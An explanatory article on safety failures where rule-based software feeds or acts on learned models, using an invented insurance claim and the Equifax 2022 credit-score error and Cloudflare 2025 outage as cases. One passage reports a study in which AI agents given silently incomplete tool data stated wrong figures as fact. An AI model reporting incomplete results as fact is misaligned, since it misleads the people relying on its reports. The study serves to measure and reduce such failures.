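# Safety failures where rule-based automation meets learned models

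## Rule-based software, learned models and how they are joined

Rule-based automation is software that follows steps and conditions people wrote in advance. Examples include scripts, database queries, alert rules and workflow engines (programs that move a case from one desk or system to the next). A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. Its developers choose a general form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit past examples. Learned models range in size from statistical credit scores with a dozen inputs to the large language models behind chatbots. Banks, hospitals, insurers and websites run both kinds of software together, and some of their failures arise at the interface, where rule-based software passes data to a model or acts on its output.

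Rule-based software and learned models tend to fail differently. A rule does the same thing every time, and a programmer can read the code to find out what it will do. It fails in cases its authors did not foresee. For example, an insurer's program might reject any claim for damage dated before the policy began. It may work for years, then wrongly reject a claim because the customer's policy got a new start date when her insurer merged with another.

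A learned model handles variety better than rule-based software, but it returns a plausible answer to almost any input, even when that answer is worthless. A fraud model given a claim for minus $40 will return a number as it would for any other claim. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned drone-racing pilot that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it once the track changed a little. Models also pick up accidental patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear, so it could mistake a dog in snow for a bear.

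### One claim, three joins

Suppose a burst pipe floods Maria's kitchen and she claims $4,200 from her insurer. (Maria, the insurer and all the figures about them are invented.)

Rule-based software processes Maria's claim first and prepares the input for a model. An intake program looks up her policy, subtracts one date from another to get the policy's age in days, and counts her claims from the past five years. It writes these results and the claim amount into a row of numbers. Each number is a feature, meaning an input value for the model. The model receives only this row, so if the row is wrong, the model has no other information about Maria's kitchen with which to correct it.

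Next, software acts on the model's output. The fraud model returns a score of 0.83, a number for other software or people to act on. The insurer's workflow engine has a threshold, a fixed value at which a score triggers an action. Somebody set it at 0.80, so the engine freezes the payment and opens an investigation. If a claims handler reads the file and releases the money anyway, that is an override, a decision that replaces the model's recommendation.

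Finally, the insurer may use an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using other software. The agent reads Maria's emails and the plumber's invoice, then makes a tool call, a structured request that makes another program do something. The call names the payment program, the claim number and the sum of $4,200. The learned model determines what to request, and the rule-based program carries it out. The AI company Anthropic described such tools in 2025 as "a contract between deterministic systems and non-deterministic agents". The payment program does the same thing each time it gets the same request, while the agent may make that request, a different one or none. The agent also uses whatever the payment program sends back in its later steps.

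### What a score is worth

Whether 0.80 is a sensible threshold depends on how the model performs across many claims. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the model scores 80 of the fraudulent claims and 495 of the honest ones above the threshold. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true, is 80 out of 575, or about 14%, so roughly six of every seven customers under investigation have done nothing wrong.

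Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, the same model at the same threshold would catch 800 of them, given its 80% sensitivity, and wrongly flag 450 honest customers, given its 5% false-alarm rate. Its positive predictive value would rise to 64%. An insurer that buys a model because of a rival's results can therefore get very different results from the same code.

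A model is calibrated if the probabilities it outputs match how often the predicted events occur. For example, about 80% of the claims it scores at about 0.8 should turn out to be fraudulent. Maria's insurer has a badly calibrated model, since every flagged claim scored above 0.80 and only 14% were fraudulent. The model may still be useful for ranking claims from least to most suspicious, but a programmer who writes a rule that treats a score of 0.83 as an 83% chance of fraud has misunderstood the score. The National Academies also say that engineers should calibrate a model on data as close as possible to the data it will process in use.

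### Loud and silent failure

A loud failure shows itself at once, for example through an error or a crash. If the claims database goes down and the intake program stops, a technician gets a call. A silent failure produces outputs that look normal, so nobody gets a warning. For example, the lookup of Maria's earlier claims might time out, and the intake program might fill the gap with a zero. Because zero is a valid number of earlier claims, the model returns a reasonable-looking score and the workflow continues.

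*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives a stricter definition of silent failure for agents and their tools: the call appears to succeed, the information it returns is inadequate for the task, and the user or downstream agent is not adequately notified of this.

Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners to pick their five main problems with models in production. Nineteen chose silent failure, more than any other problem. The same number said they learned of a malfunctioning model from user feedback, after users had already encountered the fault. The survey can't establish how common silent failures are because it covered only 30 volunteers, recruited partly through LinkedIn and Reddit.

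In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools of four agents in 2,100 runs. When a tool refused access, the agents admitted that they had no answer in 78% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, they stated a wrong answer as fact in 38% of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 after adding up the half of the rows it received; the correct figure was $48,750. The agents had the same abilities in both situations, but the tools differed in whether they clearly reported the failure.

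Ordinary software fails silently even when no experimenter has planted a fault. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent queries containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one mistake. Typically the database ignored a misnamed filter and counted everything, in one case giving a figure 691 times too large. In a test environment with faults of this sort, seven openly available models passed on a wrong count in 74% of runs. Three GPT-5.6 models did so in about 70%, so using a stronger model helps little.

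When a system detects that a part has broken, it needs a plan. It can fail open, which means carrying on without the part. If the fraud model is down, for example, the insurer pays claims without checking them for fraud. It can fail closed, which means stopping, so Maria gets no money for her wet kitchen. Or it can fail stale, which means using the last known good data, such as last night's copy of the policy records, and assuming that little has changed since. The best choice depends on whether a wrong payment or a late one does more harm. All three plans start only when a fault is detected, so the zero in Maria's claims history, which would go unnoticed, would not trigger any of them.

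### Five ways for the two sides to disagree

The insurer's programmers can test the intake program and find that it produces a complete row for every claim, while its data scientists find the model accurate on past claims. Even if both results are correct, the joined system can fail, because the program and the model each depend on assumptions about the other that neither test checks.

The simplest mismatch is in data format. The intake program writes the date of the flood as 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and the model's code reads it as 4 March. On the 13th of a month the same bug would cause an error, because there is no 13th month, and somebody would fix it. The model's output can also have the wrong format. *LIDL* (2026), a study of defects where code meets a language model, lists output that does not match the structure the code requires.

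Unit errors are harder to spot because a bare number doesn't show its unit or scale. If the intake program starts to record amounts in cents, Maria's $4,200 arrives as 420,000, which is a valid number but an alarmingly large claim. If a new version of the model returns scores from 0 to 100, almost every claim clears a threshold of 0.80.

The two sides can also differ on meaning, using one name for two things. "Claim date" may be the day the pipe burst or the day Maria filled in the form. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineer Mary Shaw (2026) retells a forty-year-old example from Nancy Leveson about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. The requirement read: "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were." The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took it to mean values in the software, such as the setting of the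 catalyst valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, the program left it open and the reactor overheated. The system contained no learned model. A format check would not have helped, because a value can fit the required structure and still be wrong, as *RITE* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work on agents' tools.

Problems can arise when the rule-based software and the model use data from different times. Maria renewed her policy yesterday, but the model's features come from a copy made the night before, which doesn't show the renewal. Agents can have a worse timing problem, which *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calls timeout after dispatch. The payment program has started or even finished the payment when the connection drops, so the agent gets no confirmation. If the agent tries again, Maria may get paid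 twice.

The last disagreement is over who may decide what. The data scientists may have meant 0.83 as a reason for a person to look at the file, while the workflow's developers treated it as grounds for withholding money. With an agent, both teams can make wrong assumptions about authority. The payment program's developers expected only authorised clerks to use it, and the agent's designers expected the program to refuse anything improper, so each team left the check to the other.

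### Where the idea comes from

Software engineers knew about mismatched components well before learned models became common. Shaw points to a 1995 report by Garlan and colleagues, who tried to build a system from components designed for reuse. The components used incompatible message protocols, and several were each built to run the main control loop. Their developers had documented them in good faith, but had not realised which details would matter to other developers.

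*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argued that learned models make this old problem worse. Technical debt is the later cost of shortcuts taken to release software quickly, and the paper located much of it in "system-level interactions and interfaces". It estimated that at least 95% of the code in a mature system might be "glue code" that moves data in and out of the machine-learning code.

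Their most important argument is that a change to one part of a model can't be isolated from the rest. In conventional software, a programmer can often repair one module and leave the others alone. A model combines its features, so a shift in one can alter the weights of all the others the next time the model is trained. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". As a result, fixing a fault can do damage. If Maria's insurer has always undercounted earlier claims, the model has fitted itself to the undercount, and correcting the count will make its scores less accurate.

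Sculley and colleagues also described several of the disagreements above. They objected to passing predictions between systems as raw numbers with no record of how to use them, and warned that a threshold set by hand may stop being valid when the model trains on new data. They also described "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. An example would be the insurer's pricing department raising premiums based on fraud scores without telling the fraud model's owners. They concluded that testing the components, and even the whole system, before release is not enough because the world changes, and recommended monitoring live behaviour. The paper draws on experience rather than measurements, so it makes a good case for how these failures happen but doesn't estimate their frequency.

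*Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya, 2021) defines a mismatch as a problem caused by incorrect assumptions that data scientists, software engineers or operations staff make about some part of the system. Twenty interviews yielded 140 examples. The largest share of the missing pieces of information, 36%, concerned the trained model itself, often because nobody had supplied test cases or a specification with it. The study counted only problems that shared information would have prevented, so it cannot show what fraction of all failures are mismatches. It found just three examples involving the form and meaning of live input data, although nearly everyone in its follow-up survey rated that information as important. The researchers guess that many teams already know their own data well.

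Language models have not made integration easier. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (2024) examined 100 open-source projects built around them and found more than three types of integration defect in 77%. Testing practices also seem to lag. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or ought to test. Accuracy and related properties were by far the most common answer. Some properties cannot be checked with such tests. For instance, only a test of the whole system can show whether a model slows down other programs on the same computer.

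In 2025, a National Academies committee wrote that learning algorithms, "however advanced, are only components of an overall system", and that researchers had concentrated almost entirely on how those components perform in isolation. It gave two reasons why this focus is inadequate for safety. First, the gap in reliability is large. The best image classifier it cited was right 97% of the time on a standard test, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. Second, a conventional component can be tested against a written specification, but a learned component has only a set of training examples, which can never cover every input.

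A system can still be safer than its parts. The committee suggests surrounding the model with other safeguards, such as radar that keeps working when a camera's object recognition fails. *Safety*, a lecture from a Carnegie Mellon University course on machine learning in production, says that engineers can build safe systems from unreliable components, and that a system built from reliable components can be unsafe. If that is right, a more accurate model does not by itself make Maria's insurer safer to deal with.

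The committee studied only physical systems, such as cars, medical robots and power grids, though it acknowledged that purely digital systems can also do harm. It limited itself to knowledge as of the end of 2024. Cloudflare's 2025 outage, which involved an oversized input file for a bot-detection model, falls outside the study's scope because it occurred in a purely digital system.

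## Equifax, 2022: a coding error sends lenders wrong credit scores

Equifax is one of three large US credit bureaus, companies that record people's borrowing and sell that information to lenders. For about three weeks in March and April 2022, it sold wrong credit scores because a program that prepared the inputs for scoring models was using the wrong date. The models had not changed. They returned scores in the usual range from the wrong inputs, and lenders used those scores to approve, refuse or price loans.

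### From a credit file to a decision

A credit file records a person's accounts, their opening dates, payments made and missed, and inquiries, which are requests by companies to see the file. Rule-based software first reduces the file to attributes, the credit industry's name for features, such as the age of the oldest account and the number of inquiries in the past month. Both of these examples depend on today's date, as the age of Maria's policy did.

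A model then turns the attributes into a score. Its developers fit it to the attributes and repayment records of earlier borrowers, so a high score means a person's attributes resemble those of people who repaid. FICO, which produces the best-known US credit scores, makes some of the models that use Equifax's attributes.

The lender applies its own rules to the score. Equifax (2022) explained in a notice to consumers after the error that these rules often include scores from several sources and may weigh facts such as savings, employment and debt relative to income. A lender's software can refuse everyone below a cut-off score, or the lender can charge more interest in lower score bands. Some lenders build their own scores from the bureau's data, so a wrong attribute can affect a loan decision even if the lender never looks at a FICO score.

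### The wrong date

The fullest official account is the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending. According to the order, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server on 17 March 2022, and the server then calculated certain attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB gives the example of whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) named account age and recent inquiries as affected attributes, citing an anonymous industry source who relayed what Equifax had told resellers of its data.

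The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into its production environment, the live system that serves customers. The agency did not publish the fixed date or explain what the code was for. The code was plausibly written to freeze the date during tests, which programmers often do so that a sample file gives the same result on every run. In a live system, a frozen date would cause this fault.

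Equifax began investigating on 22 March, five days after the change, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement over the same error. It partly fixed the problem on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April, which probably explains why Equifax and the regulators give different end dates. The settlement mentions "unexpected score values" but does not identify who noticed them. In a U.S. Senate letter (2022), two senators and a representative asked Equifax how it had found the errors.

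The error lasted another 17 days after Equifax began to look into it. It is unclear when the company worked out the cause, or whether it could have gone back to the old code sooner. Lenders heard about the problem in May, after they had made decisions with the wrong scores.

### How many people

Published counts of the people affected range from 139,000 to about 4 million because they measure different things. Equifax reported a wrong score or attribute to somebody else for about 4 million people, counting even the smallest errors. According to the CFPB, which relied on Equifax's analysis, over 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 had scores at least 25 points too low. Equifax (2022) had told the public that fewer than 300,000 people saw a shift of 25 points or more. That figure does not separate rises from falls, so it may include people whose scores were too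 high.

Equifax estimated that the error had lowered the scores of about 76,000 people in New York. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reported that the state's attorney general counted over 77,000 because she included soft inquiries, which are checks that don't affect a person's score. Pennsylvania's figure of 51,000 excludes soft inquiries.

Equifax told Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, that the error might have affected about 12% of scores. The anonymous source said that fewer than 9% of mortgage scores moved by up to 10 points, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Equifax concluded that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. The CFPB wrote that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Both statements could be true, and neither gives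 the number of people whom lenders wrongly refused.

### What 25 points can do

Suppose Daniel applies for a car loan on 28 March 2022. (Daniel, the lender, the server's date and all the numbers are invented.) The lender refuses anyone who scores below 660. The scoring model adds up points for each attribute. It gives 35 points if the oldest account is between two and five years old, and 60 if it is older. Daniel got his first credit card in mid-January 2017. The server's date is stuck at 1 December 2021.

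| | Correct date | Stuck date |
|---|---|---|
| Date used | 28 March 2022 | 1 December 2021 |
| Age of oldest account | 5 years 2 months | 4 years 10 months |
| Points for that age | 60 | 35 |
| Points for everything else | 612 | 612 |
| Score | 672 | 647 |
| Decision at a threshold of 660 | Approve | Refuse |

The model gave the right score for the row it received, and the lender's rule worked as written. Daniel still doesn't get his car.

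Another lender might approve him but charge 10% interest instead of 7%. On $20,000 over five years, he would pay about $425 a month instead of $396, or roughly $1,735 more in total.

Equifax was right that a shift in a score need not change a decision. With this lender's threshold of 660, an applicant who drops from 780 to 755 still gets the loan, and one who drops from 600 to 575 would have been refused anyway. A 25-point fall changes the decision only for people who should have scored from 660 to 684. The harm depends on where lenders set their thresholds and how many applicants are close to them, which Equifax could not work out from its own data alone.

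A stuck date can also raise a score. Suppose Priya applied to four lenders in the past two weeks, which would normally lower her score. If the program counts inquiries in the month before 1 December, it finds none. Her score comes out too high, and she gets a loan the lender would otherwise have refused. She has no reason to complain, and the lender will notice only if she stops paying.

### Why the scores looked normal

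An account age of four years and ten months is a valid age, 647 is a valid score and a refusal is a routine decision. Checks on format and range would have passed all of them, just as they would pass the false zero in Maria's claims history. (Cloudflare's oversized file, by contrast, crashed the software that loaded it.)

People outside Equifax could not easily have caught the error. A lender has no correct score to compare with the one it buys. A borrower can get a free copy of his credit report and dispute mistakes in it, but Equifax has repeatedly pointed out that the error did not change the reports. Daniel's report would correctly show a card opened in January 2017. Repayment records eventually expose bad scores, but they take months or years to build up, and they cover only people who got loans, so a lender never learns whether somebody it refused would have repaid.

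The company's reassurance about credit reports also did not cover the attributes it sold to lenders. The CFPB found that Equifax had sold incorrect attributes as well as incorrect scores, so some lenders who did their own modelling started from wrong data. Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022) reminded lenders that they must correct wrong credit data and make sure that the data they entered into its automated underwriting software was accurate.

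### Checks that could have caught it

One way to catch such a fault is to compare the software's output before and after a release. Credit analysts often use the population stability index (PSI) for this. They sort people into bands, and if a share *e* of people fell into a band before the release and a share *a* afterwards, they add up this quantity over all the bands:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

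The index is zero if the shares have not moved. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

The index depends heavily on what the analysts compare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of applicants scored below 660 before a release and 20.6% did afterwards. With two bands, below 660 and above, the index is about 0.0002, too low to prompt an investigation. Now suppose that 60% of applicants used to have at least one inquiry in the past month, and that the stuck date cuts this to 15%. The index for that attribute is 0.96. A score combines many attributes, and some people's rises can offset other people's falls, so a large fault in one attribute can leave the overall distribution of scores almost unchanged. A bureau that monitors only scores could easily miss it.

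Replay is more sensitive because it compares each file with itself. The bureau runs a set of stored credit files through the old code and the new code and looks at every score that differs. If the release was not supposed to alter scores, a single difference is a reason to stop the release. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes a similar comparison that Equifax made in 2022, after the error, between the affected scores and simulated scores from the corrected system. Equifax could evidently rerun old cases, but that does not prove it could have done so quickly before each release.

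Replay can miss the fault, though. Testers often set the same date for both runs to make them comparable, and if that date matches the frozen one, the faulty code gives the right answers. A better test runs the same file as of two dates a month apart and checks that every account has become a month older, which would not happen if the date were frozen.

A bureau can also release new code in stages, for example by sending 1% of requests through it for the first week. Four million people in about three weeks is roughly 180,000 a day, so five days at 1% would have affected about 9,000 people. This assumes a steady flow of requests and that Equifax would have halted the release on the day it began to investigate, though it actually kept selling scores.

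The plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that Equifax relied on outdated systems and inadequate testing, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. Equifax said in August 2022 that the faulty server was old and due for replacement, and that its new cloud system would have more controls and monitoring to detect such problems.

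### What the settlements required

The CFPB ordered Equifax to involve its internal Change Advisory Board in reviewing any system change that the company could reasonably expect to have a material effect on consumers' files or on reports based on them. Equifax must also monitor the results of its changes once they are live. Monitoring looks more useful against this kind of error because it covers any change, while the review can miss a change that programmers think is harmless. The CFPB let Equifax choose the method and did not require distribution checks or replay.

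Pennsylvania required code review before release and training on keeping test and production systems apart. In New York, Equifax agreed to update its policies for changing software, improve its training for developers and regularly monitor incident reports, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025). These requirements may matter less if nobody checks compliance. The CFPB stopped monitoring TransUnion, another of the three bureaus, almost three years early, according to American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*.

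The CFPB also fined Equifax $15 million, but that single penalty covered the whole order, most of which concerns unrelated failures in how Equifax handled consumers' disputes about their files. The CFPB found failures including that Equifax usually accepted a lender's answer to a dispute without any review and that it let deleted mistakes reappear in files. It did not say how much of the penalty was for the scores. The state settlements covered only the scoring error and were much smaller, at $725,000 in New York, for penalties and restitution, and $485,000 in Pennsylvania. Equifax also offered to reimburse lenders and insurers who corrected their customers' rates, and dozens accepted.

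### Equifax's position on liability

Equifax has never accepted liability. It agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings, which no court has tested. It expressly denied wrongdoing in the Pennsylvania settlement and admitted none in the New York one.

Consumers sued in August 2022 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Seven plaintiffs alleged that the error had lowered their scores by between 26 and 170 points. The lead plaintiff said that she ended up paying $504 a month for a car loan after lenders had preapproved her in January for one at $350. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Seeks Dismissal In 'Glitch' Lawsuit* (2023), Equifax replied that the error was a simple human mistake and that the Act punishes only knowing or reckless violations. It also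 argued that a credit score is a "professional judgment" about a person, unlike a factual entry in a report.

The argument about judgment has some merit, since nobody can prove that Daniel's true creditworthiness is 672 and not 680. But the age of his credit card is a matter of fact, and an error like this one arises in that kind of input.

In September 2023 Judge Leigh Martin May let the claim of wilful violation go ahead. Maatman, Riley and McCormack (2023), in *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*, reported that she saw Equifax's plan to replace the old system as a sign that the company knew it was outdated. She dismissed the negligence claim because the plaintiffs had not shown that Equifax owed them a duty of care. She did not decide whether the allegations were true.

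Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle the class action while denying liability, and the judge gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). A final hearing is due on 22 January 2027. If all 4 million people claimed, each would get at most $25, before lawyers' fees and other costs. The fund pays all valid claims equally, so a person whose score moved by two points can receive as much as one who lost a loan.

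## Cloudflare, 2025: an oversized input file for a bot-detection model

Cloudflare runs a large network that sits between websites and their visitors. The network stores copies of pages near readers and blocks attacks before they reach a site's own servers. On 18 November 2025, much of it returned error pages for about three hours because a file listing the inputs of Cloudflare's bot-detection model had grown too big. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet-monitoring company ThousandEyes, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services.

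Cloudflare explained the failure in unusual detail. Less than 12 hours after the outage began, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published the database query behind the fault and a picture of the code that crashed (*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince, 2025). Banks and hospitals rarely publish anything like this, and the public record of the Equifax error lacks even the date on which the server was stuck. A blogger who writes about failures in complex systems could not recall another public write-up with that level of detail (*Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, Surfing Complexity, 2025).

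### From a permission change to a crash

Cloudflare's model estimates the probability that a person sent a request, using features such as browser signals and session characteristics. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, the result is a score from 1 (almost certainly a bot) to 99 (almost certainly a human). Website owners then write threshold rules, such as blocking every request that scores below 30.

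The model's features come from a configuration file. Because bots change quickly, a program rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network. The program queried a database for the columns in a certain table and made each column a feature.

The database runs on a cluster, a group of servers that each hold part of the data. Users query tables in a database called "default", and those tables fetch their data from underlying tables in a second database, "r0". Until that day, users who listed columns saw only those in default. At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see the tables in r0. The change was part of a project to run each query under the account of the user who made it, which would keep one user's bad query from affecting others.

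The program that built the feature file used a query of this form:

```
SELECT name, type FROM system.columns
WHERE table = 'http_requests_features'
```

The query names a table but no database. Once r0 became visible, the query matched the table in both default and r0 and returned duplicate columns. One more condition limiting the search to default would have prevented this. The new permissions worked as intended and the list of columns was accurate, but whoever wrote the query had assumed that the list would only ever cover one database.

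The proxy, the program that handles each visitor's request, reserves memory for the features in advance and accepts at most 200, well above the 60 or so that the model was using. The new file had more than 200. Prince says that the rows "more than" doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120, and he does not explain how the file exceeded 200. Perhaps the table had more columns than the model used.

The proxy checked the number of features and correctly produced an error, but the code that received the error didn't handle it. Cloudflare wrote its newer proxy in Rust, a programming language in which a function that might fail returns either a value or an error, and the programmer has to deal with both. A shortcut called `unwrap` takes the value and crashes the program if there is an error. The programmer used `unwrap`, perhaps because the file came from Cloudflare's own software and had three times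 as much room as it needed, so it seemed certain to load. Prince does not give the reason, and Surfing Complexity warns against assuming that the programmer was sloppy.

The limit was meant to save memory and caught the duplicates only by accident. If it had been 500, the file might well have loaded, and the model would have received a list with repeated features. Nobody has published how that would have affected the model's scores.

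### Why the network kept recovering

Errors reached customers by 11:28. An automated test detected them at 11:31, and staff began investigating at 11:32. It took them until 13:37 to become confident that the feature file was the cause.

One reason is that the errors came and went. Engineers were gradually updating permissions across the database cluster, and every five minutes the query ran on some part of it. When that part had the new permissions, the query produced a bad file and machines around the world failed. They recovered when a later run on a part without the new permissions produced a good file. Eventually the whole cluster had the new permissions, so every file was bad and the network stayed down.

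Prince calls this pattern very unusual for an internal error. His staff suspected a DDoS attack, in which many machines flood a target with requests, because a network of hijacked devices called Aisuru had recently launched several large ones. Then Cloudflare's status page went down too, even though it does not run on Cloudflare's network. This was a coincidence, but it led some of the team to think somebody was attacking both.

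The gradual change to the database made the mistake harder to find. It also did not limit the damage, since a query on any updated server could send a bad file to the entire network. Engineers normally prefer gradual changes because they limit the damage from a mistake.

On the forum Hacker News, the user gucci-on-fleek asked why the repair took so long. Prince replied that the team had first thought it was under attack, then had no way to insert a good file into the distribution queue, and then had to restart processes on many machines. Errors had appeared first in London, and his staff thought the attack was coming through WARP, a Cloudflare service that carries traffic from people's devices. Prince confirmed that they had shut down WARP in London for this reason.

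Cloudflare's own security measures also hindered staff and customers. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's recovery plan from 19 December, says that access controls kept staff from tools they needed to fix the problem. Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, failed to load on the dashboard's login page, so most customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide by 14:30, though some services took until 17:06 to recover.

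### One bad file, two proxies

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one, and both received the bad file. The new proxy crashed and returned errors. The old proxy kept running but wrongly gave every request a bot score of zero.

Cloudflare's documentation defines a score of zero as "not computed" and warns that it does not mean a request is safe or human. But a customer's rule only compares numbers. Zero is less than 30, so a rule that blocks scores below 30 would block everybody.

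The effect depended on how a customer had worded the rule. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, a page of sample rules updated in April 2026, includes several versions that work almost identically on a normal day. With every score at zero, they would do very different things:

| Rule | Effect when every score is zero |
|---|---|
| Block scores below 30 | Blocks people and bots |
| Block a score of exactly 1 | Lets people and bots in |
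| Test visitors with scores above 1 and below 30 | Lets people and bots in without a test |

Prince mentions only the first effect. He writes that customers with rules to block bots would have seen many false positives, meaning real visitors the rules treated as bots. By the same logic, a site with one of the other rules would have lost that protection without any obvious sign. Customers whose rules did not use bot scores noticed nothing.

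A hypothetical concert ticket shop that was on the old proxy and blocked scores below 30 would have shut out its fans and logged them as blocked bots. Its staff would expect many blocked bots when a popular concert went on sale, so they might have concluded that the protection was working well, whereas customers on the new proxy knew that something had broken.

The same file therefore caused server errors in the new proxy and a silent failure in the old one. The server errors did more damage that day, so at 13:05 engineers moved two of Cloudflare's internal services to an earlier version of the proxy. But Prince's graph of the outage counts server errors, so it would not include fans whom the ticket shop turned away.

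Like the false zero in Maria's claims history, this zero replaced missing data. Cloudflare's scale made the problem worse because low scores mean "bot". If high scores had meant "bot" instead, the same zero would have let everyone in.

### Remedies

Prince promised to check files that Cloudflare generates as strictly as files that come from users. Programmers usually write checks for user input that is too long, malformed or malicious, but they tend to trust files from their own company's software. A check for size or repeated names would have rejected the oversized file. Prince also promised more kill switches, which turn off a feature across the whole network. With one for bot detection, staff might have restored traffic well before they understood the fault, though they would first have had to suspect bot detection.

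The December plan identifies two interfaces where Cloudflare should have expected failure. The first is where the bot-detection module reads the feature file. If the module can't use a new file, it should fall back on settings known to work, and Cloudflare would at worst lose some recent fine-tuning of the model. The second is between the module and the rest of the proxy. If the whole module fails, the proxy should let requests through instead of dropping them.

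The plan's top priority was to release configuration changes in stages, as Cloudflare already did with new software. New software went first to its own employees' traffic, then to free customers, and then to growing shares of everyone else. If a monitored measure got worse at any stage, the system automatically restored the old version. Configuration changes, including new feature files, skipped these stages and checks and reached most of the network within seconds.

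Cloudflare (2025) also set out how its systems should behave when a configuration file is corrupt or too large. They should log the error, then either use a version known to be good (failing stale) or pass traffic without scoring it (failing open). Failing stale suits the feature file because a five-minute-old list of features is nearly as good as a new one. It needs an alarm, though, because if machines reject every new file and keep the old one, the model can fall weeks behind the bots while everything appears to work.

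Failing open keeps websites up but lets bots in, and an attacker who learned how to crash the module could get past it. That is unacceptable for some systems. Cloudflare Access, which controls who can log in to companies' internal applications, failed closed in November. Most people who tried to log in got an error page, but nobody got in without authentication. Cloudflare said some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. The ticket shop might rather close for an hour than sell every seat to resellers' bots, while a news site would probably rather stay open.

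Some customers made this choice during the outage by sending visitors straight to their own servers, without Cloudflare's protection. ThousandEyes saw the first do so at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. X followed at around 13:40 and became reachable again, but network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. Some organisations stayed off Cloudflare for a day or more. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies that had improvised this way, including who approved the changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

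### A kill switch causes the next outage

Cloudflare went down again on 5 December, before it had finished the repairs. No learned model was involved this time. To protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, engineers were releasing a change in stages that made the proxy hold more of each request in memory. During the release they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool just then, so they turned it off with a kill switch.

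The kill switch used the global configuration system, which reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare said it had never applied the kill switch to this type of rule. The proxy skipped the rule as intended, but a later line of code tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist, and crashed. The bug had existed for years. Customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic were down for around 25 minutes, even though automated alerts went off within three minutes.

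In December the old proxy crashed and the new one was unaffected, so neither version was safer against every fault. Prince's remedies in November had included more kill switches, and now a kill switch had caused an outage. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) argues that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail. It still strongly favors kill switches because they help with problems that nobody foresaw. Both views seem right, and they suggest that engineers should test a kill switch on every kind of rule it can turn off.

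The same post warns against reading too much into two outages in three weeks, since random events often cluster. If a company had 12 outages a year at random, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about 0.005%. So the timing alone doesn't show that Cloudflare was getting less reliable. But the two outages also shared a cause, since in each one a configuration change reached the whole network at once. Cloudflare believed its planned changes would have limited the December outage if they had been ready.

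### What Cloudflare had finished by 2026

Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that the programme was complete, a month after its target date. A new system called Snapstone now packages most configuration changes, releases them in stages and reverses them if monitoring shows a problem. If the proxy can't read a new feature file, it keeps the old one, or fails open if there is no old one.

Cloudflare also banned `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and AI tools review new code against this and other rules. It set up backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff took part in an emergency drill on 7 April 2026.

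Cloudflare says if the November fault happened again, it would affect only a small percentage of traffic before its new system caught it. That is easy to believe for the new proxy's crash, but the announcement describes drills and routine releases and gives no example of a serious fault that the system stopped.

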